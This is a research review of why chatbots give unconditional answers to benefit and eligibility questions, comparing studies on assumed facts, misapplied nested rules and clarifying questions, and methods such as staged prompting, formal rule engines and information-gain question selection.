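A chatbot that tells Ann "yes" without mentioning benefits may have assumed that she gets a qualifying benefit. It may have been given the rule and misapplied it, or ended a list of requirements too soon. Or it may have learned in training that people prefer a plain answer. Experiments show that models assume facts and misapply rules. The evidence on shortened lists and on training is weaker and mostly indirect.

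### Filling in facts the user didn't give

When a question leaves out a fact, a language model may answer for the case most common in its training text. For example, many English web pages about income tax are about American tax, so a question that names no country could get an answer about American tax.

In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) wrote three replies to each of six legal questions to show what a model could do instead. In one question, a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks how many days they have to file a claim, but doesn't say where they live. The default reply gives a general deadline of 30 days. The broad refusal declines to give legal advice about housing. The narrowed reply explains that the deadline depends on the location, the lease and the date of notice. It offers to describe the usual steps for requesting a repair, and asks where the tenant lives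 and when they gave notice.

Taranukhin and Shwartz labeled all six narrowed replies adequate and all the refusals inadequate. They also labeled one of the six default replies adequate. It went to someone who had lost a federal case against a private company and asked whether they had 30 days to appeal. They did, so refusing to answer would have withheld useful information. In a matching question, the opponent is the Department of Veterans Affairs, a federal agency, so the deadline is 60 days.

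No model wrote any of the pilot's 18 replies, so the pilot illustrates the failure but isn't evidence that chatbots behave this way. In the Veterans Affairs question, the user names the department, so no fact is missing, and a model that answered "30 days" would have overlooked an exception.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version without its main subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and only 27 of those 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

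In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. It was right only on the complete version in 97 of these cases, and only on the incomplete version in 20. Since both versions have the same correct answer, a difference in difficulty between questions can't explain the gap. Users also had little warning from the wording, since 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge such as "I think", compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones.

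These models had instructions to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from asking. But "this chief" makes no sense on its own, while Ann's question looks complete, so models might ask even less often about her benefits.

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese without naming a country. Without further instructions, the four models from American developers used China's rules in 42.9% of their replies to Chinese prompts, but only 0.4% of their replies to English ones. A Chinese speaker living in London could therefore get a fluent explanation of the wrong country's rules.

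Telling the models to give only one answer made this much worse. The share of replies that relied on a single country's rules rose from 37.1% to 75.6% for the American models, and from 44.4% to 71.7% for the three Chinese ones. The instruction contained no information about the user's location, so the pressure to commit must have caused the increase. However, the prompts were short topic phrases, and people writing about their own problems would often give more clues about their location.

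The source of these defaults is less clear. Wang and Suresh suggest that American institutions dominate English training text, while Chinese text more often concerns institutions in China. They also list human feedback in training, differences in translation and hidden settings added by the providers as possible causes, but their experiment can't separate these explanations.

A test on Indian investments involves a fact more like the kind Ann leaves out. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) asked models how much an investor would receive from selling units in a fund. A resident of India would receive Rs 552,835. An investor living abroad would receive about Rs 16,500 less, because the fund must withhold tax on the gain. When Yadav and colleagues removed the investor's residency from the records, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the resident's figure in all 20 runs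 and never pointed out that the residency was missing.

They had chosen that model because it failed in earlier trials, so the result shows that the error can happen but not how often. When the records did include the deciding fact, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked it up unprompted and got all 20 runs right. Newer models may be much better at noticing that they need a fact. But a chatbot usually has no file on Ann, so it would have to ask her or state the condition.

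The newest models also did well in a test where the data showed both possible answers. Indian funds come in two versions with different fees, and the user didn't say which one they held. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol pointed out the choice the user had left open in every answer that Yadav and colleagues could score. Nearly all the answers that picked a version or a way of investing without saying so came from five of the other nine models.

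### Losing exceptions with every fact supplied

A model can also apply a rule wrongly when it has the rule's full text and all the facts. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a test designed to isolate this failure. Language models were given a rule and every fact they needed about an applicant, set out as a list of labelled values, and asked whether the applicant met the requirement. They didn't have to search for an exception in another document.

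The 225 scenarios fall into four sections. Two cover real requirements for British citizenship, one on knowledge of life in the UK and the other on English language. The other two use invented texts: a law on certifying spacecraft crews and an insurance policy for construction projects. The citizenship rules have alternative routes but little nesting. The invented texts have exceptions to exceptions, with three levels in the spacecraft law and five in the insurance policy.

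The models answered most scenarios three times, and the majority answer counted. Where a table cell has two figures, the first is the score from March 2026 and the second is the score from April. The April tests on construction insurance included 16 extra scenarios.

| Model | Life in the UK (56) | English language (43) | Spacecraft (68) | Construction insurance (58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.6%, 100% |
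| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 89.7%, 98.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 91.2%, 88.2% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 97.7% | 75.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 48.8% | 45.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 79.3%, 87.8% |

GPT-5-nano took only 48 of the spacecraft scenarios. An eighth model, GPT-5.3, took only 11 of the insurance scenarios and got seven right.

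The results on real rules are reassuring. To meet the requirement for knowledge of life in the UK, an applicant needs only one of several things, such as passing the test, having a medical exemption or being 65 or over. Every model tested on this section got all 56 scenarios right. So a capable model can handle a plain list of alternatives in an official guide when it has the page and the facts. The more serious errors came from the invented texts.

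The spacecraft law requires flight readiness, which means at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age or mission. Written with "and" and "or", the rule is:

requirement met = (500 hours and a licence) or (aged 60 or over and not orbital) or 1,000 hours

An applicant meets the requirement if any one of its terms is true. The next table lists four applicants who all meet it and shows how many of three runs each model got right in March.

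| Applicant | 500 hours and a licence | 60 or over, not orbital | 1,000 hours | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | No | No | Yes | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Aged 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, suborbital | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Aged 22, 1,001 hours, no licence, orbital | No | No | Yes | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Aged 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital | Yes | No | No | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

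Simpson and colleagues describe two types of error. In "exemption anchoring", a model correctly identifies that the applicant fails the main requirement but gives too little weight to other ways of qualifying. In "exception chain collapse", it fails to work out which exception overrides which. They think most of the models treated the 1,000-hour exemption as if it depended on age, which would explain the answers about the 59-year-old.

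The 60-year-old applicant, by contrast, has a licence and far more than 500 hours, so they meet the main requirement and need no exemption. Claude Opus 4.6 still answered "ineligible" every time. The loss of the age exemption may have led the model to overlook the main requirement, but the experiment doesn't test that.

In the March tests, every error was a wrongful refusal, the opposite of Ann's bare "yes". The difference makes sense because a model that overlooks a requirement tends to approve too many people, while one that overlooks another way to qualify tends to refuse too many. For example, a model could wrongly refuse someone who qualifies for a funeral payment only through a Support for Mortgage Interest loan.

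Simpson and colleagues reran Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the seven spacecraft scenarios it had failed, and it failed all 70 runs. A month later, a model with the same name failed only one of the 68 scenarios. That change is very unlikely to be due to chance. The provider may have altered the model without announcing it, so a score from one month may not hold in the next.

A more explicit instruction didn't solve the problem either. Simpson and colleagues told Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. Its wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but it now wrongly approved 20 applicants, including people with 499 flight hours or an expired medical certificate. Its accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 64.7%. GPT-5.4 got one scenario wrong with this instruction and none without it. The researchers tested only one such instruction in full, so another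 might work better.

By April, the strongest models were making almost no mistakes on the original scenarios, so Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder ones about construction insurance. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 each got 19 right, and Opus 4.7 got 18. All three approved the same claim, although an earlier clause had ruled it out. GPT-5.4 had answered at once at its default setting, and it got all 20 right when set to reason briefly first. This suggests that some of these errors come from answering without working through the rule, but the difference is a single scenario.

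All three authors work for Aethis, which develops the rule engine they propose and is piloting it in UK immigration work, so the company has an interest in finding that language models fail. The engine's perfect score on the 225 scenarios is weak evidence of its accuracy, because the answer key comes from the same formal rules that the engine runs. The construction answers came from an author who isn't a lawyer, and no insurance expert checked them. Still, the paper discloses the company's interest, links to the scenarios, and reports several results that weaken its own case. It also withdraws an earlier finding that the team could not reproduce.

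The experiment shows that some models misapply a rule even when they have all the information they need, but it doesn't show that nesting is the cause. The spacecraft section differs from the citizenship sections in subject, facts and the wording of its rules, as well as in depth. A better test would express the same rule at several depths and change nothing else. None of the eight models is among the newest, and how quickly the original errors disappeared suggests that the strongest models of late 2026 would make few of them.

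In the investment test, GPT-4.1 also had the information it needed for the case of the investor abroad. It looked up the residency in every run when given a checklist with instructions to gather the facts, and it could state the 30% withholding rate when asked, but it still gave the amount before tax. When the question explicitly asked for the amount after tax, it applied the rule in all ten runs. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that models misjudge conditions more often than they skip them.

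### Stopping a list early

A model writes its reply piece by piece and can end it at any point. A reply that names two of four requirements already reads like a complete answer, so the model might stop there, especially if it learned from short answers. This is a plausible explanation for why a chatbot tells the visa applicant about the passport and the proof of funds but not the tuberculosis test, though there is little direct evidence for it.

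*ImmigrationQA* (Shportun, 2026) reports what looks like an example. Shportun used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to turn US immigration documents into 17,058 questions and answers, then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, on most of them. The trained model answered 16.8% of 101 test questions fully correctly. In one recurring error, according to Shportun, it gave the first condition in a list correctly and then stopped.

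His example question is which rights US immigration officials must mention in a NOIR, a notice that they intend to reverse a decision in someone's favour. The reference answer lists the rights to rebut the allegations, to have a lawyer at no expense to the government, and to ask for a hearing before an immigration judge. The model mentioned a hearing and a lawyer but not the right to rebut. Stopping early wouldn't produce this answer, because the model left out the first right on the list and included the last.

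The model also had no source text and had to answer from memory. It may never have learned that the notice must mention a right to rebut. The answers in the dataset average only 23.5 tokens, so it may equally have learned to answer briefly. Shportun gives examples of each type of error but no counts, and a model this small is weak evidence about current chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also without source text, answered 24.8% of the same questions fully correctly, but he doesn't break down its errors.

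Another of his examples fits the failure better, although he doesn't class it as a shortened list. The question is what an officer should do after finding that an applicant has shown extreme hardship. The correct answer is to decide whether to grant the waiver in light of all the circumstances. The model replied that the officer should approve the application. The reply treated one requirement as the only one, so an applicant who read it would think that showing hardship guarantees approval.

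The best evidence that models leave out items they could provide comes from Arunkumar's tests, in which most of the smaller models explained refusals much better when told to give every rule. But his limit of two to four sentences may have caused the omissions.

Researchers could test whether a model stops early by shuffling the list in the guidance. If the model tends to drop whatever comes last, the missing item should change with the order. Yadav and colleagues did something similar with tables that showed the returns for both versions of a fund. In 130 of the 145 answers that gave both figures, the model began with the one in the first column. Swapping the columns changed which figure came first in 61 of 84 pairs. The order of the source therefore affects the order of the answer, but these answers all included both figures, so the test doesn't show that models drop later items.

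### Training that may favour direct answers

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by having people or other models compare its replies, then making the preferred kind more likely. Many systems use a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. If raters prefer a clear "yes" to a question about benefits, a chatbot could learn to answer without asking for missing details, even if it can recognise that they are missing.

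Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One example was who played Annie, since a different actress played her in each of the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, they nearly always did. No model included a clarifying question in more than about 5% of its replies to ambiguous questions.

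The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models also labelled clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgements may reflect a tendency to answer "ambiguous" whenever someone raises the possibility. The models are old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the best.

Adding relevant passages, as a chatbot does when it searches official guidance, made the models' answers more accurate but made clarifying questions even rarer. The passages didn't help models recognise ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie think models treat the presence of a passage as a sign that they can answer. A chatbot that retrieves the funeral guide might then be less likely to ask Ann about her benefits, even though the guide shows why they matter.

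Su and Cardie attribute the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it to the rewards used in training, but they didn't change or measure those rewards. A model could also answer directly because the text it first learned from contains more answers than clarifying questions. The request may matter too, as it did when Wang and Suresh demanded a single answer. Their experiment shows that instructions can push a model to commit to one answer. This makes similar pressure in training plausible but doesn't show that it exists.

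Raters could create this pressure without disliking questions, if they judge each reply before seeing the rest of the conversation. A rater comparing "yes, you can claim" with "do you get any of these benefits?" may find the first more useful, because the value of the question depends on what comes next. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a way to correct for this, in which annotators see the final answer that each clarifying question leads to and choose based on whether it matches what they had in mind.

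Under that method, training rewards a question only if it leads to a better answer than a direct reply would. If the two do equally well, training rewards the direct reply, which is a sensible way to keep the model from learning to ask needlessly. In Ann's case, training should reward a question about benefits, because her answer changes the result, but not one about her husband's illness, which would only take up her time.

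Some evidence also counts against a general bias towards direct answers. *LHAW* (2026) gave models long tasks with missing information and let them question a simulated user. Counting only runs where the model asked something, GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38%, and the Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. These figures rely on another language model's judgement, but they suggest that developers' choices differ and that some models now err towards asking too much.

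GPT-6.1 Sol also behaved differently from most models in the investment tests. Yadav and colleagues gave models a single figure that had an unclear label and didn't measure what the user had asked about. Seven of the eight models were wrong 69% to 90% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 of 126 answers, about 30%, and mostly pointed out the problem or asked a question.

Benchmark scoring could also encourage chatbots to guess. Sadi and colleagues cite the argument that guessing is the best policy on a test that rewards only correct answers. ConditionalQA's scoring works this way when the guide contains an answer. A developer who chose between training methods by such scores would favour the one whose model guesses more. This follows from the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether developers' choices have actually made chatbots ask users fewer questions.

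None of these studies compares how human raters or reward models score a bare answer, a conditional answer and a clarifying question. Researchers could test this fairly easily by writing all three replies to Ann, keeping them similar in length and tone, and seeing which a reward model scores highest. They would need to control for length because, as Taranukhin and Shwartz note, people and models sometimes score longer replies higher even when the content is no better. This might help a conditional answer, which is usually longer than a bare one.

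### Telling the causes apart

Fixing a chatbot requires knowing which of these problems it has. Updating its documents won't help if it already has the right page but misapplies it. One way to find the problem is to change one thing at a time and see whether the answer improves. Ann's bare "yes" could be tested as follows.

| Change | If it repairs the answer, the likely problem is |
|---|---|
| Add "I don't get any benefits" to her scenario | The model had assumed a fact |
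| Give the model the current eligibility page | It lacked the rule or had an old version |
| Tell it to state every condition she hasn't settled | It could find the conditions but normally left them out |
| Supply the fact and the page, with no improvement | It misapplies the rule |

Adding a fact can help for more than one reason. A sentence saying that Ann gets no benefits supplies that fact, but it also signals that benefits matter. Yadav and colleagues addressed a similar problem by varying which facts Gemini 3.1 Pro had to supply. When it had to supply the deciding fact about the investor, it looked the fact up and answered correctly every time. When it had to supply unrelated facts instead, it still opened the investor's profile but got the case of the investor abroad right in at most one of five runs. So the improvement came from naming the right fact, not just from making the model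 consult the records.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, supplied missing details on a larger scale. They used a language model to find incomplete questions in several well-known benchmarks, and it flagged from 16% to more than 50% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. When they completed these questions and kept the same reference answers, models' scores consistently rose, so some errors that looked like missing knowledge were caused by missing details in the questions. Huang and colleagues treat the gains as an upper limit, since a real chatbot isn't told in advance which details the user has in mind.

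In one of the investment cases, supplying the rule solved a different problem, outdated knowledge. GPT-4.1 had learned India's tax rules before they changed in July 2024 and kept applying the old ones. It got the tax right in none of five runs without the current rule and in all five with it. More facts about the investor could not have corrected that error. In the experiment by Simpson and colleagues, by contrast, the models had the full rule from the start and some still failed.

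A change in instructions needs the most careful checking because it can make a model cautious in every case. Yadav and colleagues told a small model, gpt-oss-20b, to compare the question with what each figure measured before answering. On 53 questions with unclear data, its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9, but its plainly correct answers also fell from 11 to none, and the number of cases in which it asked the user something rose from one to 33. It also asked unnecessary questions in 21 of 53 cases with clear data. An instruction that makes a chatbot ask Ann about her benefits should therefore also be tested on a version of her message that already mentions Universal Credit.

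If an instruction does bring out the missing conditions, the model may have been stopping early or may have learned to leave qualifications out. Shuffling the visa documents could also help distinguish these explanations. A model that stops early should drop whichever document comes last, while one that avoids qualifications should drop the tuberculosis test wherever it appears, because only that document has a condition attached.

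Prompts alone can't show whether training on people's preferences created the habit. Researchers would need to compare versions of the same model from before and after that training. If the later version recognises open conditions equally well but mentions them less often, the training is probably responsible. They could then train another copy with rewards for useful questions and see whether it mentions the conditions more often.

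## Methods for finding, stating or asking about conditions

A general reminder to cover every condition barely helped the models that Zhao and colleagues tested. More specific methods split the work into stages, turn the guide into rules that a program can run, or get the missing fact from the user.

### Prompting in stages

Chain of Condition, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts from the question, the scenario and the relevant sections of the guide. The model first finds the conditions and sorts them into groups, each joined by "and" or "or". It then labels each condition as satisfied, contradicted or not mentioned. For this step it receives the whole subsection around a condition, because a bullet such as "is the biological father of the child" makes little sense alone. A short Python program works out which unmentioned conditions still matter, and the model uses the labels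 to write the answer.

In the rule for the Funeral Expenses Payment, the four benefits form an "or" group, while the relationship and the place of the funeral form an "and" group. Ann must meet both groups. The formulas in the paper use two shortcuts. One satisfied condition settles an "or" group, and one contradicted condition settles an "and" group. The program then reports every unmentioned condition in the groups that are still unsettled. Worked through by hand, the formulas give these results:

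| Ann's scenario | Benefits ("or") | Relationship and place ("and") | Conditions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None mentioned | Relationship satisfied, place not mentioned | Four benefits, place |
| Adds "I get Housing Benefit" | Settled | Relationship satisfied, place not mentioned | Place |
| Adds "the funeral will be in Jamaica" | None mentioned | Settled | Four benefits |

The first two results are right, although the first leaves out that Ann needs only one of the four benefits. The third is wrong, because a funeral in Jamaica rules her out whatever benefits she gets. The formulas mark a group as settled without recording whether it is true or false, so one false group can't settle the whole rule. Giving each group one of three values (true, false or unknown) would fix this, since "false and unknown" is always false.

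The next table gives exact-match scores on ConditionalQA for the method and other ways of prompting GPT-3.5. In Self-Ask, the model writes and answers its own intermediate questions.

| Prompt | Answers | With conditions | With conditions, conditional questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59.5 | 23.9 | 12.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 59.3 | 45.4 | 13.1 |
| Self-Ask | 54.9 | 41.3 | 13.5 |
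| Code Prompting | 60.4 | 50.8 | 8.5 |
| Chain of Condition | 64.6 | 52.9 | 18.9 |

Much of the gain came from the Python program. When GPT-3.5 had to solve the logic itself, its score with conditions fell from 52.9 to 36.7, although its answers stayed the same. The model was evidently better at judging single conditions than at combining them. But even with the program, it scored only 18.9 on the questions that need a condition.

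These tests also gave the model the sections where ConditionalQA's annotators had found their evidence. The score with conditions was 48.5 when the model received the whole guide instead, and 42.1 when it received sections chosen by a search component. The search found only about 70% of the relevant material, and no later step can restore a condition that the model never received. Lin and colleagues left questions that, like Ann's, have several conditional answers to future work.

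Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024), in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, changed the format of the text instead. Their method, listed in the table as Code Prompting, has a model rewrite the question and the guide as code, with a variable for each key fact and an "if" block for each condition. The original sentences stay as comments. The model then reads the code, which is never run, and answers in ordinary language.

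On ConditionalQA, using code instead of plain text raised GPT-3.5's F1 for answers from 58.7 to 60.6, but lowered the scores of two open models, Mixtral and Mistral, by two to three points. On ShARC, GPT-3.5 lost eight points and the open models gained five to six. The largest gain, 22.5 points, came on puzzles with conflicting rules about board games. Code seems to help more with complicated logic than with long official prose. In the *KGCaRe* experiments, GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored about six points lower on ConditionalQA with code than with plain text.

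Both methods are now outdated, because they made up for weaknesses of models like GPT-3.5. Many current models reason at length before answering, without a special prompt. Later work still uses a separate check. In the method from *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), a model first identifies the missing information, and a second step verifies the result. The second step corrected up to 37% of the first step's errors, depending on the dataset.

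*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models on questions that lack a necessary fact, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. In the original version of one puzzle, Rekha sits between Shalini and Neetu. In the altered version, the only information is that she sits with them, so the order is unknown, but a strong model may still name the person in the middle. Training on such pairs is meant to make models less likely to assume missing facts, though seating puzzles are very different from benefit rules.

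### Naming the conditions before answering

A simpler change is to have the model list the possible conditions first and then give an answer for each. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,000 ambiguous general-knowledge questions. One question is when the US left the gold standard. The answer could be 1933, when people in the US lost the right to convert dollars into gold; 1968, when the legal requirement for gold reserves ended; or 1971, when President Nixon ended international convertibility.

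The researchers retrieved Wikipedia passages for existing ambiguous questions. GPT-4o drafted pairs of conditions and answers from the passages, and human annotators checked the reasoning and citations. Only 40% of the drafts were satisfactory without changes, but this rose to 85% after two more rounds of feedback. The work took 150 hours and cost about $1,000 in model fees. The team estimated that people working without the model would need at least half an hour per question.

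Eight models received the passages in three ways. A language model scored their answers from 0 to 1 against the key.

| Model | Ordinary retrieval prompt | Model names conditions first | Conditions supplied from the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GLM4-plus | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Average of all eight | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Naming the conditions first helped every model, but some of the gain probably comes from the format. The answer key has about two answers per question, so a reply that gives only 1971 loses marks even if it is what the user wanted. GPT-4o also has an advantage because it drafted the key. The prompt can also lead to extra answers, and GLM4-plus gave about one too many per question. In Ann's case, the extra answer could be a "no" branch that doesn't apply to widows. The added step also makes users wait longer.

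The conditions in CondAmbigQA are mostly different readings of a question, and they don't come from official guidance. Ann's question has one reading but leaves out a fact about her. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) is closer to her case. In its medical questions, a fact about the patient changes the usual answer, and the question writers record both answers. A scorer could therefore tell when a model has given the usual answer and ignored that fact.

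### Rules that a program can search or run

*KGCaRe* turns the guide's text into a graph. A language model breaks the text into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "applicant – must submit – form". A second prompt adds conditions, exceptions and alternatives, and a third derives further statements from the ones already found.

To answer a question, the system looks up its key terms in the graph, and the model discards irrelevant statements. If the remaining statements aren't enough, the model suggests new terms to look up. It also receives passages from an ordinary search, in case the graph has gaps. In the paper's example, a woman whose husband died at work asks about Bereavement Support Payment. The search starts from "money" and "died", then moves on to "claimant" and "applicant". The answer is "yes", provided that she is under pension age and lives in the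 UK.

With GPT-4o, this raised F1 on ConditionalQA from 62.3 for ordinary retrieval to 67.6. On the conditional questions, F1 rose only from 45.3 to 48.9, below the 52.0 scored by HybridContextQA, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. The small Mistral model improved much more on those questions, from 21.1 to 57.2. That put it ahead of GPT-4o, but with only 63 conditional questions, the gap amounts to about five answers. The scores appear to cover the answers alone, so a better score doesn't establish that the replies stated the right conditions.

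A graph helps a model find the rules, but the model still has to apply them. The eligibility module that Simpson and colleagues propose also handles that step. A language model reads the legislation and guidance and writes formal rules, each with a citation to its source. A solver, a program that evaluates logical formulas, then applies the rules to a person's facts. Each route to qualifying is a separate branch, and one true branch is enough. Under the invented spacecraft law, the solver therefore still applies the 1,000-hour exemption when a main requirement fails, whereas some of the language models seem to have missed the exemption because of the failed requirement. The same facts and rules always give the same result, even if a provider changes its language model. On 949 cases from nine LegalBench tasks, the module was significantly more accurate than each of three frontier models, by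 up to 41 percentage points. This is better evidence than its perfect score on the company's own scenarios. However, the company also chose the nine tasks, and GPT-5.4's largest deficits came mainly from the prompt format.

The company's scenarios include every fact, but members of the public rarely provide them all. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish system that collects the facts in conversation. It uses a formal model of the official process, which records the possible steps, which steps must come before others and the obligations each step creates. The formal model determines the next question, and the language model only converts the user's reply into one of the permitted values.

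The prototype covers an 11-page Danish guideline for close contacts of people infected with Covid-19. When the chatbot asks whether the user lives with the infected person and the user types "No way, it is my neighbor", the language component records "No". If a reply also seems to answer a later question, the chatbot asks the user to confirm that answer before using it. Users can see and correct the chatbot's interpretation of each reply.

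The process model can't skip a required question, but it can reach the wrong outcome from a misread reply. For example, a check confirms that the recorded value is a date, but not that it is the one the user meant. Chalkidis and colleagues have not yet measured how often such errors occur. They plan to test the system on invented cases that caseworkers have reviewed.

*PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes a less ambitious system, which leaves the conversation to staff at organisations that support people with mental health and related needs. GPT-4 extracts facts such as age, monthly income and savings, and fixed formulas estimate whether the person is likely to be eligible for each benefit. The system then suggests follow-up questions, and the staff member can choose which to ask.

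### The step from text to rules

All these systems depend on somebody, or some model, turning the text into rules correctly. Suppose a model reads the funeral guide as ConditionalQA's annotators did, and writes a rule that refuses anyone whose close relative is in work. The solver would then refuse every widow with a working brother-in-law, and would do so perfectly consistently. The correct rule needs an extra branch:

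passes the test on relatives = no close relative in work or claimant is the surviving partner

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their module guarantees only that the solver applies the rules as written, not that the search found all the relevant law or that the language model translated it correctly.

An example in *KGCaRe* shows how easily a translation can go wrong. The third prompt is supposed to derive "guardian can delegate consent to the Court of Protection" from "guardian needs consent from parents" and "parents can delegate consent to the Court of Protection". This doesn't follow, because only the parents have that power. Once the false statement is in the graph, it looks just like one from the guide.

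Errors in code can be equally hard to see. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model translated a few short rules into code. One program failed to run because the model had invented a function, which made the error obvious. Three others ran and looked plausible but were wrong, including one with a check that always came out true. The researchers noticed these errors only while preparing the paper. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that models produced usable code from US tax law, but the code had many errors and the results depended heavily on the prompt.

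The Danish team's tools for mapping text to process models rely on early language models and ignore data, so they can't identify a rule that depends on an amount or a date. Process models with more than 20 to 30 steps are also hard for people to follow, which makes mistakes harder to spot.

Simpson and colleagues have experts write test cases that the rules must pass before anyone uses them. These tests catch the errors that the experts thought of. If the experts misread the sentence about relatives as the annotators did, the faulty rule would pass. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) uses a stronger check, comparing rules derived from Korean legal texts on the status of small and medium-sized firms with records from outside the system. The Department for Work and Pensions could similarly check rules against past decisions on funeral payments, which would soon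 reveal the widows whom the misread rule refuses.

Formal rules are still easier to correct than a chatbot that reinterprets the guide for every user, because once someone finds a missing branch, one correction fixes it for everyone.

### Choosing which question to ask

When several conditions are open, a chatbot should start with the question whose reply is likely to settle the most. One way to measure this is information gain:

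information gain = uncertainty before the question − average uncertainty after the reply

If the chance of a "yes" is p, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and 0 when the answer is certain.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of people in Ann's position get one of the four qualifying benefits, 10% get Housing Benefit in particular, and 95% plan a funeral in an eligible place. If benefits and place are independent, her chance of qualifying is 0.4 × 0.95 = 38%, and the uncertainty about whether she qualifies is 0.96 bits.

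| Question to Ann | Effect of a "no" | Effect of a "yes" | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you get any of these four benefits? | She can't claim | Only the place is open | 0.84 |
| Do you get Housing Benefit? | Three benefits and the place are open | Only the place is open | 0.12 |
| Will the funeral be in the UK, the EEA or Switzerland? | She can't claim | All four benefits are open | 0.04 |
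| Did he die of cancer? | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | 0 |

For the first question, the calculation is 0.96 − (0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.29) = 0.84, where 0.29 is the entropy after a "yes", which leaves a 95% chance of qualifying. Asking about all four benefits together is far better than asking about one. If the chatbot stops as soon as the answer is certain, it needs an average of 1.4 questions when it starts with the benefits and 1.95 when it starts with the place.

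This calculation needs both the rule and realistic probabilities. *CLAIM* (2026) estimates the uncertainty without either. Several language models answer the user's question, and the system groups their answers by meaning. The more the answers differ, the higher the entropy. For each candidate question, the system simulates the user's reply, has the models answer again and calculates how far the entropy falls. It then picks the question that lowers the entropy most.

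The method could fail badly on Ann's question, because agreement between models isn't evidence that the scenario is complete. If every model answers as if she gets a qualifying benefit, all the answers will be "yes", the entropy will be zero, and no question will seem worth asking.

Information gain also ignores the consequences of a mistake. Asking whether the funeral is in an eligible location gains little information because most people would say "yes", but the few who would say "no" could end up with a large bill. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares the value of asking with the value of answering immediately. It estimates how good an immediate answer would be under each interpretation of the question, then averages these estimates, weighted by the probability of each interpretation. A bare "yes" would be a bad answer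 if Ann didn't qualify. "Yes, if the funeral is in the UK, the EEA or Switzerland" is useful wherever the funeral is, so once Ann's benefits are known, also asking about the location would add little.

### Tests in public services

In *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) tested question-asking on 82 benefits and services in New York City. Their system, ProADA, has GPT-4o turn each programme's plain-English requirements into a Python function. It runs the function before it knows anything about the user. When the function needs a missing fact, it stops, and the chatbot asks for that fact, stores the reply and runs the function again, until it returns "yes" or "no". The chatbot therefore skips questions that earlier replies have made irrelevant, but the order of questions depends on how GPT-4o wrote the code, not on which question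 would be most informative.

A language model played the users, who each wanted to know about several programmes. The table averages the results for two sets of simulated households.

| Method | F1 | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 36.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o asks its own questions | 38.1 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o reasons before each step | 35.7 | 15.8 |
| ProADA with GPT-4o | 55.6 | 16.5 |

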